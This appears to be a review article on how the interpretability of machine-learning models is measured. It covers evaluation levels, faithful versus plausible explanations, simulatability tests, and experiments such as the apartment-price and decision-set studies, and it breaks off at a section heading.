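# Measuring the interpretability of machine-learning models: tests with people, tests with simulated users, and how both can be misled

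## What it means to measure a model's interpretability

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs (a price, a diagnosis, a paragraph of text) fit a large set of examples. Large models contain billions of these numbers, and nobody can tell by looking through them why a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretability is how well people can understand a model for a given purpose. The purpose matters because a regulator who asks why a bank's model turned down an applicant needs something different from an engineer looking for a fault.

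In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, an early attempt to make the subject more rigorous, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that not every system needs to be interpretable. Software that sorts letters by postal code can stay opaque, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. Interpretability is needed when designers cannot write down everything they want. A bank may want fair lending decisions without being able to list every form of unfairness, and a hospital may train a model to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug. An accuracy figure will not reveal these omissions, because it covers only what the designers chose to measure, but someone who can follow how the model arrives at its outputs might notice them.

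Doshi-Velez and Kim described two ways that researchers at the time decided a model was interpretable. Some built a tool, found it useful in an application and concluded that people must be able to understand it. Others declared a family of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules or formulas with few terms, and then looked for the most accurate model in that family. Both approaches rely on researchers knowing interpretability when they see it, so neither can establish whether a formula with five terms is easier to understand than a model that compares each case with five stored examples.

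### A property that nobody observes directly

Researchers can count a model's parameters and compute its error rate, but they can't measure its interpretability directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats interpretability as a latent property, one that researchers infer from its effects. An experimenter can change the number of input features a model uses, the visibility of its internal workings, or the interface, and then record how well people predict the model's outputs, how closely they follow them, and whether they notice its mistakes. Interpretability supposedly connects the changes to the outcomes, but the experimenter can't set or observe it directly.

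On this view, the claim that a model "is interpretable" is incomplete without a stated outcome and group of users. A single change can also improve one outcome and damage another. This happened in the same researchers' experiments with apartment prices, where people who saw a model's formula were worse at correcting one of its large mistakes.

A result for one group of users and one task may be weak evidence about other users or tasks, because people may need different things from an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that several factors affect these needs. A decision at a hospital bedside leaves little time to read, while a scientist with a large biological data set may have days. Experts in a task have knowledge that beginners lack. Some users want to know why the model produced one particular output, and others want the general pattern across all of its outputs.

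### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests into three levels by how close each comes to the model's intended use.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task. If a tool is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors or learn something new. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for a demanding comparison with how much another person's explanation helps with the same task. This evidence is the strongest available because it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. Because these experiments take up the time of busy experts, Doshi-Velez and Kim also accepted a shortened or partial version of the task, provided that experts still perform it.

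Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. Laypeople can take part, so samples can be larger and cost less, and the experimenter can control conditions that vary in a hospital. For example, an experimenter can study which explanations people understand fastest by giving everyone the same abstract task and time limit. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output. The method's weakness is that the simplified task differs from the real one.

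Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of terms in a formula or the depth of a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions), and treats it as a proxy for how well people would understand the model. The proxy is only as good as the experimental evidence linking it to human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommended this approach mainly for types of model that human experiments had already validated, and for cases where a method is too immature to test on people or testing it on them would be unethical.

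They wanted the levels to inform one another, so they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under thirty. Statistical analysis could then find which tasks call for similar explanations. They acknowledged that filling the table would be difficult because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

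### Explanations, faithful and plausible

Many tests compare people who have an explanation with people who do not. An explanation, in this literature, is any material that should help someone understand a model's output. The same few kinds keep coming back:

- LIME makes many altered copies of one input, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on them, and displays the features with their weights in that formula.
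- Anchors searches for a short rule such that any similar input that satisfies the rule will very probably get the same output as the original.
- A prototype explanation displays the known case that most resembles the input, in a model that classifies inputs by their resemblance to such cases.
- A concept explanation links patterns inside the model to ideas that people have words for, such as "dentistry", and estimates how much each contributed to an output.
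- A written rationale is a justification in ordinary prose, which nowadays a language model usually generates.
- A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME, Anchors and prototypes with people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, cover concept explanations and written rationales, including chains of thought. Members of the public mostly don't see the raw chain of thought. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead display what appears to be a summary of it.

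An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on models that process language, describes an invented case in which the two differ. A program explains each output by highlighting parts of the input text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. The highlights have no connection with how the model works, but users perform better with them because they believe the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, which are the correct ones.

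Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users will improve whether or not explanations are faithful, as long as the model is right slightly more often when its explanations look good. They also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness, because people's judgements measure plausibility. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

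Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly. In an erasure test, the researcher deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks that the output changes, or deletes the unimportant ones and checks that it stays the same. This assumes that each word contributes independently of the others, which is often doubtful in language. Another test applies an explanation method to two models that always produce the same outputs. If the explanations differ, the method counts as unfaithful, on the assumption that identical outputs imply identical reasoning. One counter-example is enough to refute faithfulness in such tests, but confirming it might require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail a strict test eventually, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is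 for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the proxies for it rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model.

### Predicting what a model will do

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs. It is convenient to test with people because the experimenter can check each prediction against the model's output. Researchers often measure it with and without an explanation to see how much the explanation helps.

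In forward simulation, the participant sees a new input and predicts the model's output. For example, if a model decides on loans, the participant might read an application from someone with a modest income and one missed payment, then say whether the model will approve it. Answers are scored against the model's output, so if the model wrongly refuses a sound applicant, "refuse" is the right answer. When a model is usually correct, a participant who knows about lending can score well by judging the applications without considering the model at all. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by balancing the test between cases that the model got right and cases that it got wrong.

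In counterfactual simulation, participants who already know the model's output for one input predict its output for an edited version. For example, they might know that the model refused an applicant and be asked what it would do with the same application if the missed payment were removed. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally asked participants what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal switched to edits made in advance because it is hard to collect creative suggestions from many people. Their version is easier to score, but it no longer asks participants to find the change that would reverse the decision, which a refused applicant might care about.

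Either test gives misleading results if the explanation contains the answer. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward test, participants see an explanation of the same input they are asked about. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so participants can copy that estimate without understanding the model. Researchers call this label leakage. For forward simulation, Hase and Bansal addressed this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another.

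Papers often use "simulate" in two senses. A person simulates a model by predicting its outputs, and a language model simulates a person by taking the participant's place in a study. Researchers make this substitution because studies with people are slow and expensive. The language model in the participant's place is called a simulated user, and the model whose outputs it tries to predict is the task model. Poché and colleagues used simulated users throughout. Such a test has the form of a human-grounded task but involves no humans, so under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme it is a functionally-grounded proxy. Researchers need separate evidence that people would respond in the same way.

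### The common measures, with one set of prices

An invented example helps distinguish the usual measures. A model estimates the sale prices of apartments. One apartment has an awkward layout, which the model's data do not record. A participant, Ruth, first estimates that this apartment will sell for $700,000 (u1). She then guesses that the model will output $980,000 (u_m). The model actually outputs $1,000,000 (m). After seeing this, she gives a final estimate of $940,000 (u_a or u2 in the formulas below). The apartment sells for $720,000 (a).

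Simulation error is |m − u_m|, the distance between the model's output, m, and the participant's guess at it, u_m. Ruth's error is $20,000, so she has a good understanding of how the model behaves.

Deviation is |m − u_a|, the distance between the model's output and the participant's final estimate. It measures how closely she follows the model, and for Ruth it is $60,000.

Weight of advice is |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|, the change in the participant's estimate divided by the distance between her first estimate and the model's output. Ruth moved $240,000 out of a possible $300,000, which gives 0.8. A participant who ignores the model scores 0, one who averages the two figures scores 0.5, and one who adopts the model's figure scores 1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added this measure because deviation cannot distinguish a participant who moved towards the model from one who already agreed with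 it. The experimenter must collect an estimate before the participant sees any advice, and the ratio is undefined when that estimate equals the model's output. The ratio also ignores direction, so Ruth would have scored 1 if she had dropped to $400,000, away from the model's output.

Experimenters usually measure error detection with the same deviation formula, applied to cases where the model is badly wrong. In those cases, a large deviation in the right direction is a success. The model overshot the sale price by $280,000, and Ruth's final estimate was only $60,000 lower than the model's. Her prediction error, |a − u_a|, was therefore $220,000, although her first estimate had missed by just $20,000.

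A second participant, Tom, also starts at $700,000. He has little idea how the model works and guesses that it will output $800,000. After seeing the true output, he moves only slightly, to $730,000.

| Measure | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Deviation from the model | $60,000 | $270,000 |
| Weight of advice | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Prediction error | $220,000 | $10,000 |

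Ruth is ten times better than Tom at predicting the model but far worse at noticing that it has gone wrong. Researchers who recorded only simulation error would conclude that she understood the model and he did not. If they measured error detection instead, Tom would score better, though he may just be stubborn rather than good at spotting errors. Whether it is good to deviate from the model depends on whether the model is right: if the apartment had sold for $1,000,000, with every other answer unchanged, Ruth's prediction error would have been $60,000 and Tom's $270,000.

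Many newer studies ask people to accept or reject an answer instead of estimating a quantity. The useful measure in these studies is discrimination, the rate at which people accept right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. If both are expressed as rates, discrimination equals one minus their sum.

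Studies should report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers alongside the difference between them, called discrimination. In Palod and colleagues' study, users who saw only an AI system's answers to hard science problems accepted 60.4 per cent of the right ones and 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 6.2 points. Users who also read an argument for the answer accepted 74.0 and 58.0 per cent, a discrimination of 16 points. Discrimination was therefore higher in the second group even though it accepted slightly more wrong answers, but with 25 people in each group, that increase of about four percentage points is too small to rely on.

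Other studies calculate the same ability differently. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses people's stated confidence in a model's answers to compute the chance that a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that their confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which studies AI models as judges, uses signal-detection theory to estimate a judge's general readiness to accept answers separately from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

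Self-reported trust is the easiest measure to collect. Participants rate their trust or confidence in the model, often on a five-point scale. Raees and Papangelis distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is how closely a person's decisions follow the model's output. The two can differ, since a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. In the first of the apartment-price experiments, people reported slightly more confidence in a simple, visible model than in a complicated, hidden one, but their estimates were about equally close to both models' predictions. Trust ratings are still common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis selected because they measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, 20 also collected subjective ratings.

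## Experiments that change only how a model is shown

Users can see more of the workings of a short formula than of a large neural network, but the two also give different predictions. If people do better with the formula, the reason may be that its predictions were better. In their apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the same predictions and changing only what else appeared on the screen. They posted the work as a preprint in 2018 and published it in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

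The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, all laypeople in the United States who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers preregistered each experiment, meaning they filed their hypotheses before collecting the data and could not quietly change them to fit the results.

### Four displays of the same predictions

Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone could see eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number (its coefficient) and adds the results.

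In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. In four of the groups, which formed a 2×2 design, the model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. When the coefficients were hidden, people saw only which features the model used and the price it predicted. The fifth group had no model.

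Two different formulas normally give different predictions, so the researchers had to make them match. They fitted the two-feature model to real sales and rounded its coefficients. For the eight-feature model, they kept those coefficients for bathrooms and square footage and fitted only the other six. Both models explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and, for the main comparisons, chose apartments on which the rounded predictions matched. Someone with the visible two-feature model and someone with the hidden eight-feature model would therefore see the same predicted price for an apartment, such as $1.2 million.

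People are assigned to groups at random and the models make identical predictions, so a difference in behaviour between the four groups must come from the display. Comparison with the group without a model shows whether having the model helped. But making the predictions identical deliberately removes an advantage of complicated models, which tend to predict better than simple ones in fields such as image recognition.

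Participants practised on ten apartments. For each, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the sale price and then learned the real price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves, rating their confidence at each step. Ten of the twelve were ordinary, with a representative spread of model errors, including one of more than $500,000. The other two had strange layouts, and everyone saw them last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

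### One bedroom, three bathrooms

The two-feature model computes a price as follows:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with one bathroom, the formula gives $816,000. Two more bathrooms in the same space add $700,000, bringing the price to $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The formula can't account for the nuisance of having three bathrooms in a small one-bedroom apartment, or for the fact that they take up most of the living space. Both problems are obvious to anyone who looks at the features and thinks about living there.

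The researchers invented this apartment because no real one in their data led both models to make the same large mistake. It has no sale price, so the claim that the models overpriced it rests on the researchers' judgement, which is hard to dispute. The other strange apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000 and the eight-feature model at about $1.1 million. Because those two predictions differ, only the invented apartment allows a clean comparison of all four displays.

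### What people did with a visible formula

The researchers hypothesized that people would be best at predicting the output of the visible two-feature model, and would follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than they followed the hidden eight-feature model. They also expected the displays to affect how well people corrected the large mistakes. They registered no direction for this effect, although they suspected at the time that visible coefficients would help.

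These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Display | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

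The results supported the first hypothesis. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model had much lower simulation error than the other three groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the display had no effect. Showing the coefficients cut the error by $74,000 for the two-feature model, but it made people slightly worse at predicting the output of the eight-feature model.

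The second hypothesis failed, because people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Following either model would have improved their estimates, which were less accurate than the model's. All four groups still did far better than the people without a model, whose average error was almost $100,000 larger.

People rated their confidence in the visible two-feature model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001), but this greater confidence did not carry over into their estimates. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. A designer who had collected only the ratings in the first experiment would still have concluded that showing the formula made people more willing to use the model.

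For the apartment with three bathrooms, the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, all below the model's $1.5 million, so people did notice something was wrong. But those who could see the coefficients moved away from the bad prediction less than those who could not, the opposite of what had been expected (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003; an F statistic grows as groups differ more relative to the variation within them).

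For the real apartment with two bathrooms, the average distance between people's estimates and the model's prediction did not differ significantly between the displays, but people who saw the coefficients estimated the sale price clearly less accurately (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). The two measures can disagree partly because distance from the model ignores direction, so an estimate $100,000 above the model's inflated prediction counts the same as one $100,000 below it. The benefit of having a model also reversed for this apartment, as people without one came closer to the true price, presumably because they had not seen an inflated prediction that would raise their estimates.

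### Three follow-up experiments

Most Americans are unfamiliar with New York prices, which might make them rely on a model more than usual. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 750 new participants and divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to the national median. The results were nearly the same. The visible two-feature model was again the easiest to predict, with an average error of $12,000 against $20,000 to $26,000 for the others (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). People again followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). This time the researchers had registered a direction for the last hypothesis, and the data supported it. People with visible coefficients were worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). For the two-bathroom apartment, the difference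 in deviation fell just short of significance (p = 0.069).

The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, added weight of advice as a measure of how far people follow a model. This measure requires a first estimate that the model has not influenced, which was hard to get. In a small trial, people estimated the price of one apartment, saw the model, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. Those with the visible two-feature model soon began to give first estimates close to the model's predictions before they had seen them (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001), apparently because they had learned the coefficients and started to apply them. In the full experiment, participants therefore estimated all twelve prices before they knew that they would see a model, then went through the apartments again with its help.

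Weight of advice averaged 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one, but the difference was not significant (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). An extra group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as people followed the model. This time, seeing the coefficients did not detectably hurt people's ability to correct the model's predictions for either strange apartment (p = 0.337 and p = 0.847).

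The registered comparison in these three experiments does not isolate the effect of visibility on how closely people follow ordinary predictions, because it compares one visible display with one hidden display that has a different number of features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also compared both visible displays with both hidden ones and found differences. In the third experiment, people relied more on visible models, with a weight of advice of 0.64 for each, against 0.55 and 0.60 for the hidden ones (F = 10.47, p = 0.001). In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients ended up slightly further from the model's predictions (F = 5.83, p = 0.016). The researchers had not registered either comparison and the differences are small, so this is weak evidence. But they point in opposite directions, which suggests that the effect of visibility on following depends on the experimental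 procedure.

The fourth experiment went back to the large mistakes. It had 800 new participants and another 2×2 design, in which the coefficients were visible or hidden and a message flagging strange apartments as possible outliers was present or absent. Only the two-feature model took part. The researchers also dropped the step in which people guess the model's prediction, for reasons that will become clear. Alongside the familiar three-bathroom apartment they added a worse one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.1 million. The average estimates were:

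| Display | 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients were again closer to the bad predictions than people who did not, by about $110,000 on each apartment (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). The warning moved everyone further from the model's predictions. For the larger apartment, it also closed the gap between the visible and hidden displays (p = 0.996). For the smaller one, a gap of $50,000 remained, which may have been due to chance (p = 0.101).

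### Overload or anchoring?

The preprint's introduction attributes the harm of showing people how a price was calculated to information overload, meaning that a screen full of coefficients and sums draws attention away from the apartment's features, so people overlook the three bathrooms. The CHI version adds a second cause, anchoring, which is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen.

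In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the two-feature formula could work out roughly what it would predict, so they guessed high. Those with a hidden model wrongly assumed that it would take account of the odd layout and guessed lower, which gave them a better anchor for their final estimate. In the third experiment, the screen instead showed each person's own first estimate, made before the model appeared, and seeing the coefficients no longer did harm.

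The harm returned when the fourth experiment removed the guess, so anchoring on the guess cannot fully explain it, though it may have added to the harm in the first two experiments. People could also anchor on the model's prediction, which stayed in view throughout, but everyone saw the same prediction, so this cannot explain a difference between displays.

This strengthens the case for overload, though I would not call it proven. The main evidence is that the warning helped. But besides directing attention, a warning hints that the model may be wrong about this apartment, so people might have discounted the prediction without looking any harder at the bathrooms. A message that pointed out the three bathrooms without using the word "outlier" would help separate these possibilities. The experiments also do not rule out that people noticed the bathrooms but accepted the price because the displayed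 arithmetic, which added $350,000 for each of the three, seemed to justify it.

If too much detail were the problem, the visible eight-feature model should have harmed people's judgments more than the visible two-feature one. On the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, the number of features made no significant difference (F(1, 994) = 1.13, p = 0.288). Results on ordinary apartments fit the overload account better. In both of the first two experiments, people with the visible eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output, followed it least and made the least accurate estimates. However, the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the graphs, and the loss of accuracy was small, at most $16,000 in the first experiment, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

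Based on these results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second program could flag unusual cases, that people could commit to an estimate before they see the model, and that the coefficients could stay hidden until someone asks for them. Only the flag has direct experimental support. The evidence for estimating first comes from comparing the third experiment with the others, but the third also had a shorter practice phase and introduced the model much later. No one randomly assigned people to estimate before or after seeing the model, so something other than the early estimate may have protected them.

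### How far the apartment results reach

The researchers tested one kind of model, in one domain, on laypeople. They warn that experts, or people working with other kinds of model, might behave differently. Details of the two formulas could also have affected the results. Some participants may have distrusted a model that left out six features they could see, and the eight-feature formula had a negative coefficient for total rooms, which is statistically sensible but looks like a mistake. The sessions were short, and the researchers did not interview anyone or ask people to think aloud, so they cannot tell whether someone who lowered the price of the three-bathroom apartment understood why the model had gone wrong.

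The evidence on large mistakes is also narrow. It comes from three apartments, two of them invented, and the model overprices all three for the same reason. With thousands of participants, the results for those apartments are precise, but they can't show what would happen if the model undervalued a good apartment or had a fault that was obvious from its coefficients, such as a price that rose with distance from the subway.

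The researchers themselves benefited from a visible formula. They could design the invented apartments because they could see from the coefficients that the models put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms. Searching a formula for faults, with time to spare, is a different use from pricing twelve apartments in a row, and these experiments measured only the second use.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

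The apartment experiments varied complexity only by adding features to a sum. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several kinds of complexity in decision sets, models made of separate if-then rules. The full results are in their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

Participants read rules about the tastes of aliens, invented so that nobody could bring prior knowledge to the task. One rule recommends either spices, or vegetables and grains, if the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny. A parallel version replaced meals with medicines to make the stakes feel higher. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, without a machine-learning system, and asked three kinds of question. In simulation questions, participants worked out what the rules would recommend.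 In verification questions, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In counterfactual questions, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was correct.

Three experiments, each run with both meals and medicines, varied the rules in different ways:

- Size: the set had two, five or ten lines, and the recommendation in each line had two or five terms.
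- New concepts: the rules used one, three or five combinations of conditions as building blocks. In half of the questions the rules defined each combination once under a new name, and in the other half they spelled it out wherever it occurred.
- Repetition: the facts about the alien appeared two, three, four or five times in the rules.

Each participant answered questions on every version within one experiment, so the comparisons are within the same people.

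New concepts slowed people down the most. Each additional one added about six seconds to a correct answer in both the meal and medicine settings, so going from one to five added more than 20 seconds. Each extra line added about one second and each extra term in the recommendation about two, although the effect of size stayed significant in only one setting once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Repetition had no significant effect. A common way to make a decision set "interpretable" is to penalise overlap between its rules during training, which amounts to reducing repetition. These results suggest that model builders would do better to limit length and the number of new concepts.

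People were slower when the rules gave a combination of conditions a name and defined it once, by about 8 seconds with meals and 13 with medicines. This surprised Lage and colleagues, because naming a combination should make rules easier to read. They suggest that a definition makes people read two lines instead of one long one, but they did not test this. The concepts were also new to everyone in the study. A doctor who already knows what "sepsis" means might well be faster with rules that use the word.

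None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The experiments therefore show that complexity slows people down, but give no good evidence that it causes mistakes. This is probably partly because participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty would mainly make them take longer. In pilot studies with a time limit, people made many more mistakes. People did get counterfactual questions wrong more often than simulation questions, perhaps because counterfactual questions required them to work through the rules before considering the change.

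The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions. Many of those excluded had been clicking through for the money, but the filter will also have removed people who found the rules hard, the very people complexity might have misled. Ratings of difficulty broadly tracked response times and, as the researchers point out, people paid a fixed fee have a reason to dislike anything that takes longer.

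No participant could have spotted a bad recommendation, because nobody knows what an alien likes to eat. The design measures how easily people can carry out a model's instructions, like the simulation step in the apartment experiments. It doesn't measure how well they notice the model's mistakes, which visible coefficients seemed to make harder. Rules that people can follow in ten seconds might still cause them to miss a mistake.

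### Other models and other users

Lage and colleagues took the similar trends for meals and medicines as a sign that common design principles may exist, but this is a weak test because the two settings share the same logical structure with different words. Their earlier paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used human performance to select models, instead of a formal proxy such as the number of features. But the proxy that best matched people's results tended to differ between data sets. Studies also disagree about model size. Some found larger models easier to understand, and nobody has worked out whether the disagreement comes from the models, the tasks or the definitions of interpretability.

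Prediction tests can also expose a badly designed display in image classifiers. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* covers five systems that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. Using the explanations, people correctly predicted between 85 and 96 per cent of the decisions of four systems, but only 49 per cent for the fifth, ProtoPool. A stored example in ProtoPool can belong to several classes, so a resemblance to it does not point to one answer. The models differ as well as the displays, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of presentation as the apartment experiments do.

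There is less evidence about experts, and it gives little reason to think that expertise removes the problem. Lage and colleagues cite work by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) on systems that support clinical decisions. In that work, overly detailed explanations raised trust but also led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but lowered trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite research in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools for inspecting models. Neither result comes from an experiment that held the predictions fixed and varied only the display, so we still don't know how an experienced estate agent would handle the three-bathroom apartment.

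## Tests of whether explanations help people predict a model

People in the apartment experiments could see how the model worked because its formula fitted on a screen. Most neural networks have no formula that short, so their users get explanations of single outputs instead. Hase and Bansal designed a test of whether these explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Each person predicts the same outputs before and after seeing explanations, and the result is the change in their accuracy.

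### The four phases

Hase and Bansal used two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified a person's annual income as above or below $50,000 from a table of facts about them. The first was right about 81 per cent of the time, and the second about 83 per cent.

The forward test goes as follows:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's output.
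2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations of the model's outputs.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again. These inputs still have no explanations.

The counterfactual test has only two rounds. Participants first predict the model's outputs for edited inputs without explanations, then answer the same questions with an explanation of each original output. In one example, the model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. LIME's explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that counted most towards a positive output. Both words remained after the edit, which correctly suggested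 that the output would stay the same. Among participants who had LIME or prototype explanations, three of six answers were right before the explanations and five of six afterwards.

### What each control prevents

Three earlier studies had tested people on the same examples they explained. Using separate examples prevents label leakage, but participants must then remember what they learned from 16 examples, and some found this hard. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed explanations during the test without leaking the label. Their participants looked at jagged line graphs, each containing either a peak or a valley that determined its class. The explanation highlighted where this feature was, but people still had to look at the line to see whether it was a peak or a valley.

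The first round of predictions provides a baseline, which is needed because people learn about a model just by watching it. Before they saw any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted about 63 per cent of outputs on film reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. Without the first round, researchers would have credited all of this accuracy to the explanations.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that everyone went through the rounds in the same order. By the second round, participants had studied the examples twice and attempted every question once, so they might have improved even without explanations. The study had no control group that repeated the phases without explanations, which would have measured this practice effect. Practice would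 most likely make explanations look more helpful than they were, so the objection weakens the positive results more than the negative ones.

The third control is the balance between the model's right and wrong outputs. Suppose a model classifies 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. Ana ignores the model and judges each review herself, and she is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the model is. She matches the model on 72 of the 80 reviews it got right and, by making the same mistake, on two of the 20 it got wrong, so she scores 74 per cent. Ben has noticed that the model calls almost any review containing the word "funny" positive, which helps him predict 75 per cent of its outputs, including mistakes. Their scores are almost the same, although Ana knows nothing about the model.

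If the model is instead right on 50 of the reviews and wrong on the other 50, Ana matches it on 45 of the first group and five of the second. Her score falls to 50 per cent, no better than chance, while Ben's stays at 75. Balancing the test also removes a false benefit of explanations. An explanation that made Ana a better judge of films would raise her score on the first test but leave it at 50 per cent on the balanced one.

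Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In the counterfactual test, each edit had an even chance of changing the output, so participants could not do well by always repeating the original answer. This balance makes the test unlike ordinary use, where these models are wrong about one time in five or six. Researchers can therefore use the scores to compare explanations, but not to estimate how often someone would predict the model correctly in daily work.

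Some recent studies still leave this control out. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a forward test using texts chosen so that every model was 80 to 90 per cent accurate. A participant who classified every text correctly would have scored 80 to 90 per cent without thinking about the model. Other researchers use tasks that participants can't answer from their own knowledge. Baer and colleagues used artificial graphs, which were unfamiliar to everyone. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran a preliminary study with a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and relabelled the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowing about mushrooms would not help.

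Finally, participants had to answer every question, which prevents a narrow explanation from looking better than it is. For example, an Anchors rule might predict the output perfectly for reviews containing "masterpiece", but only five in 100 reviews contain that word. People would score 100 per cent if they could skip the other 95 reviews, but about 53 per cent if they had to guess.

### Two clear results out of twenty

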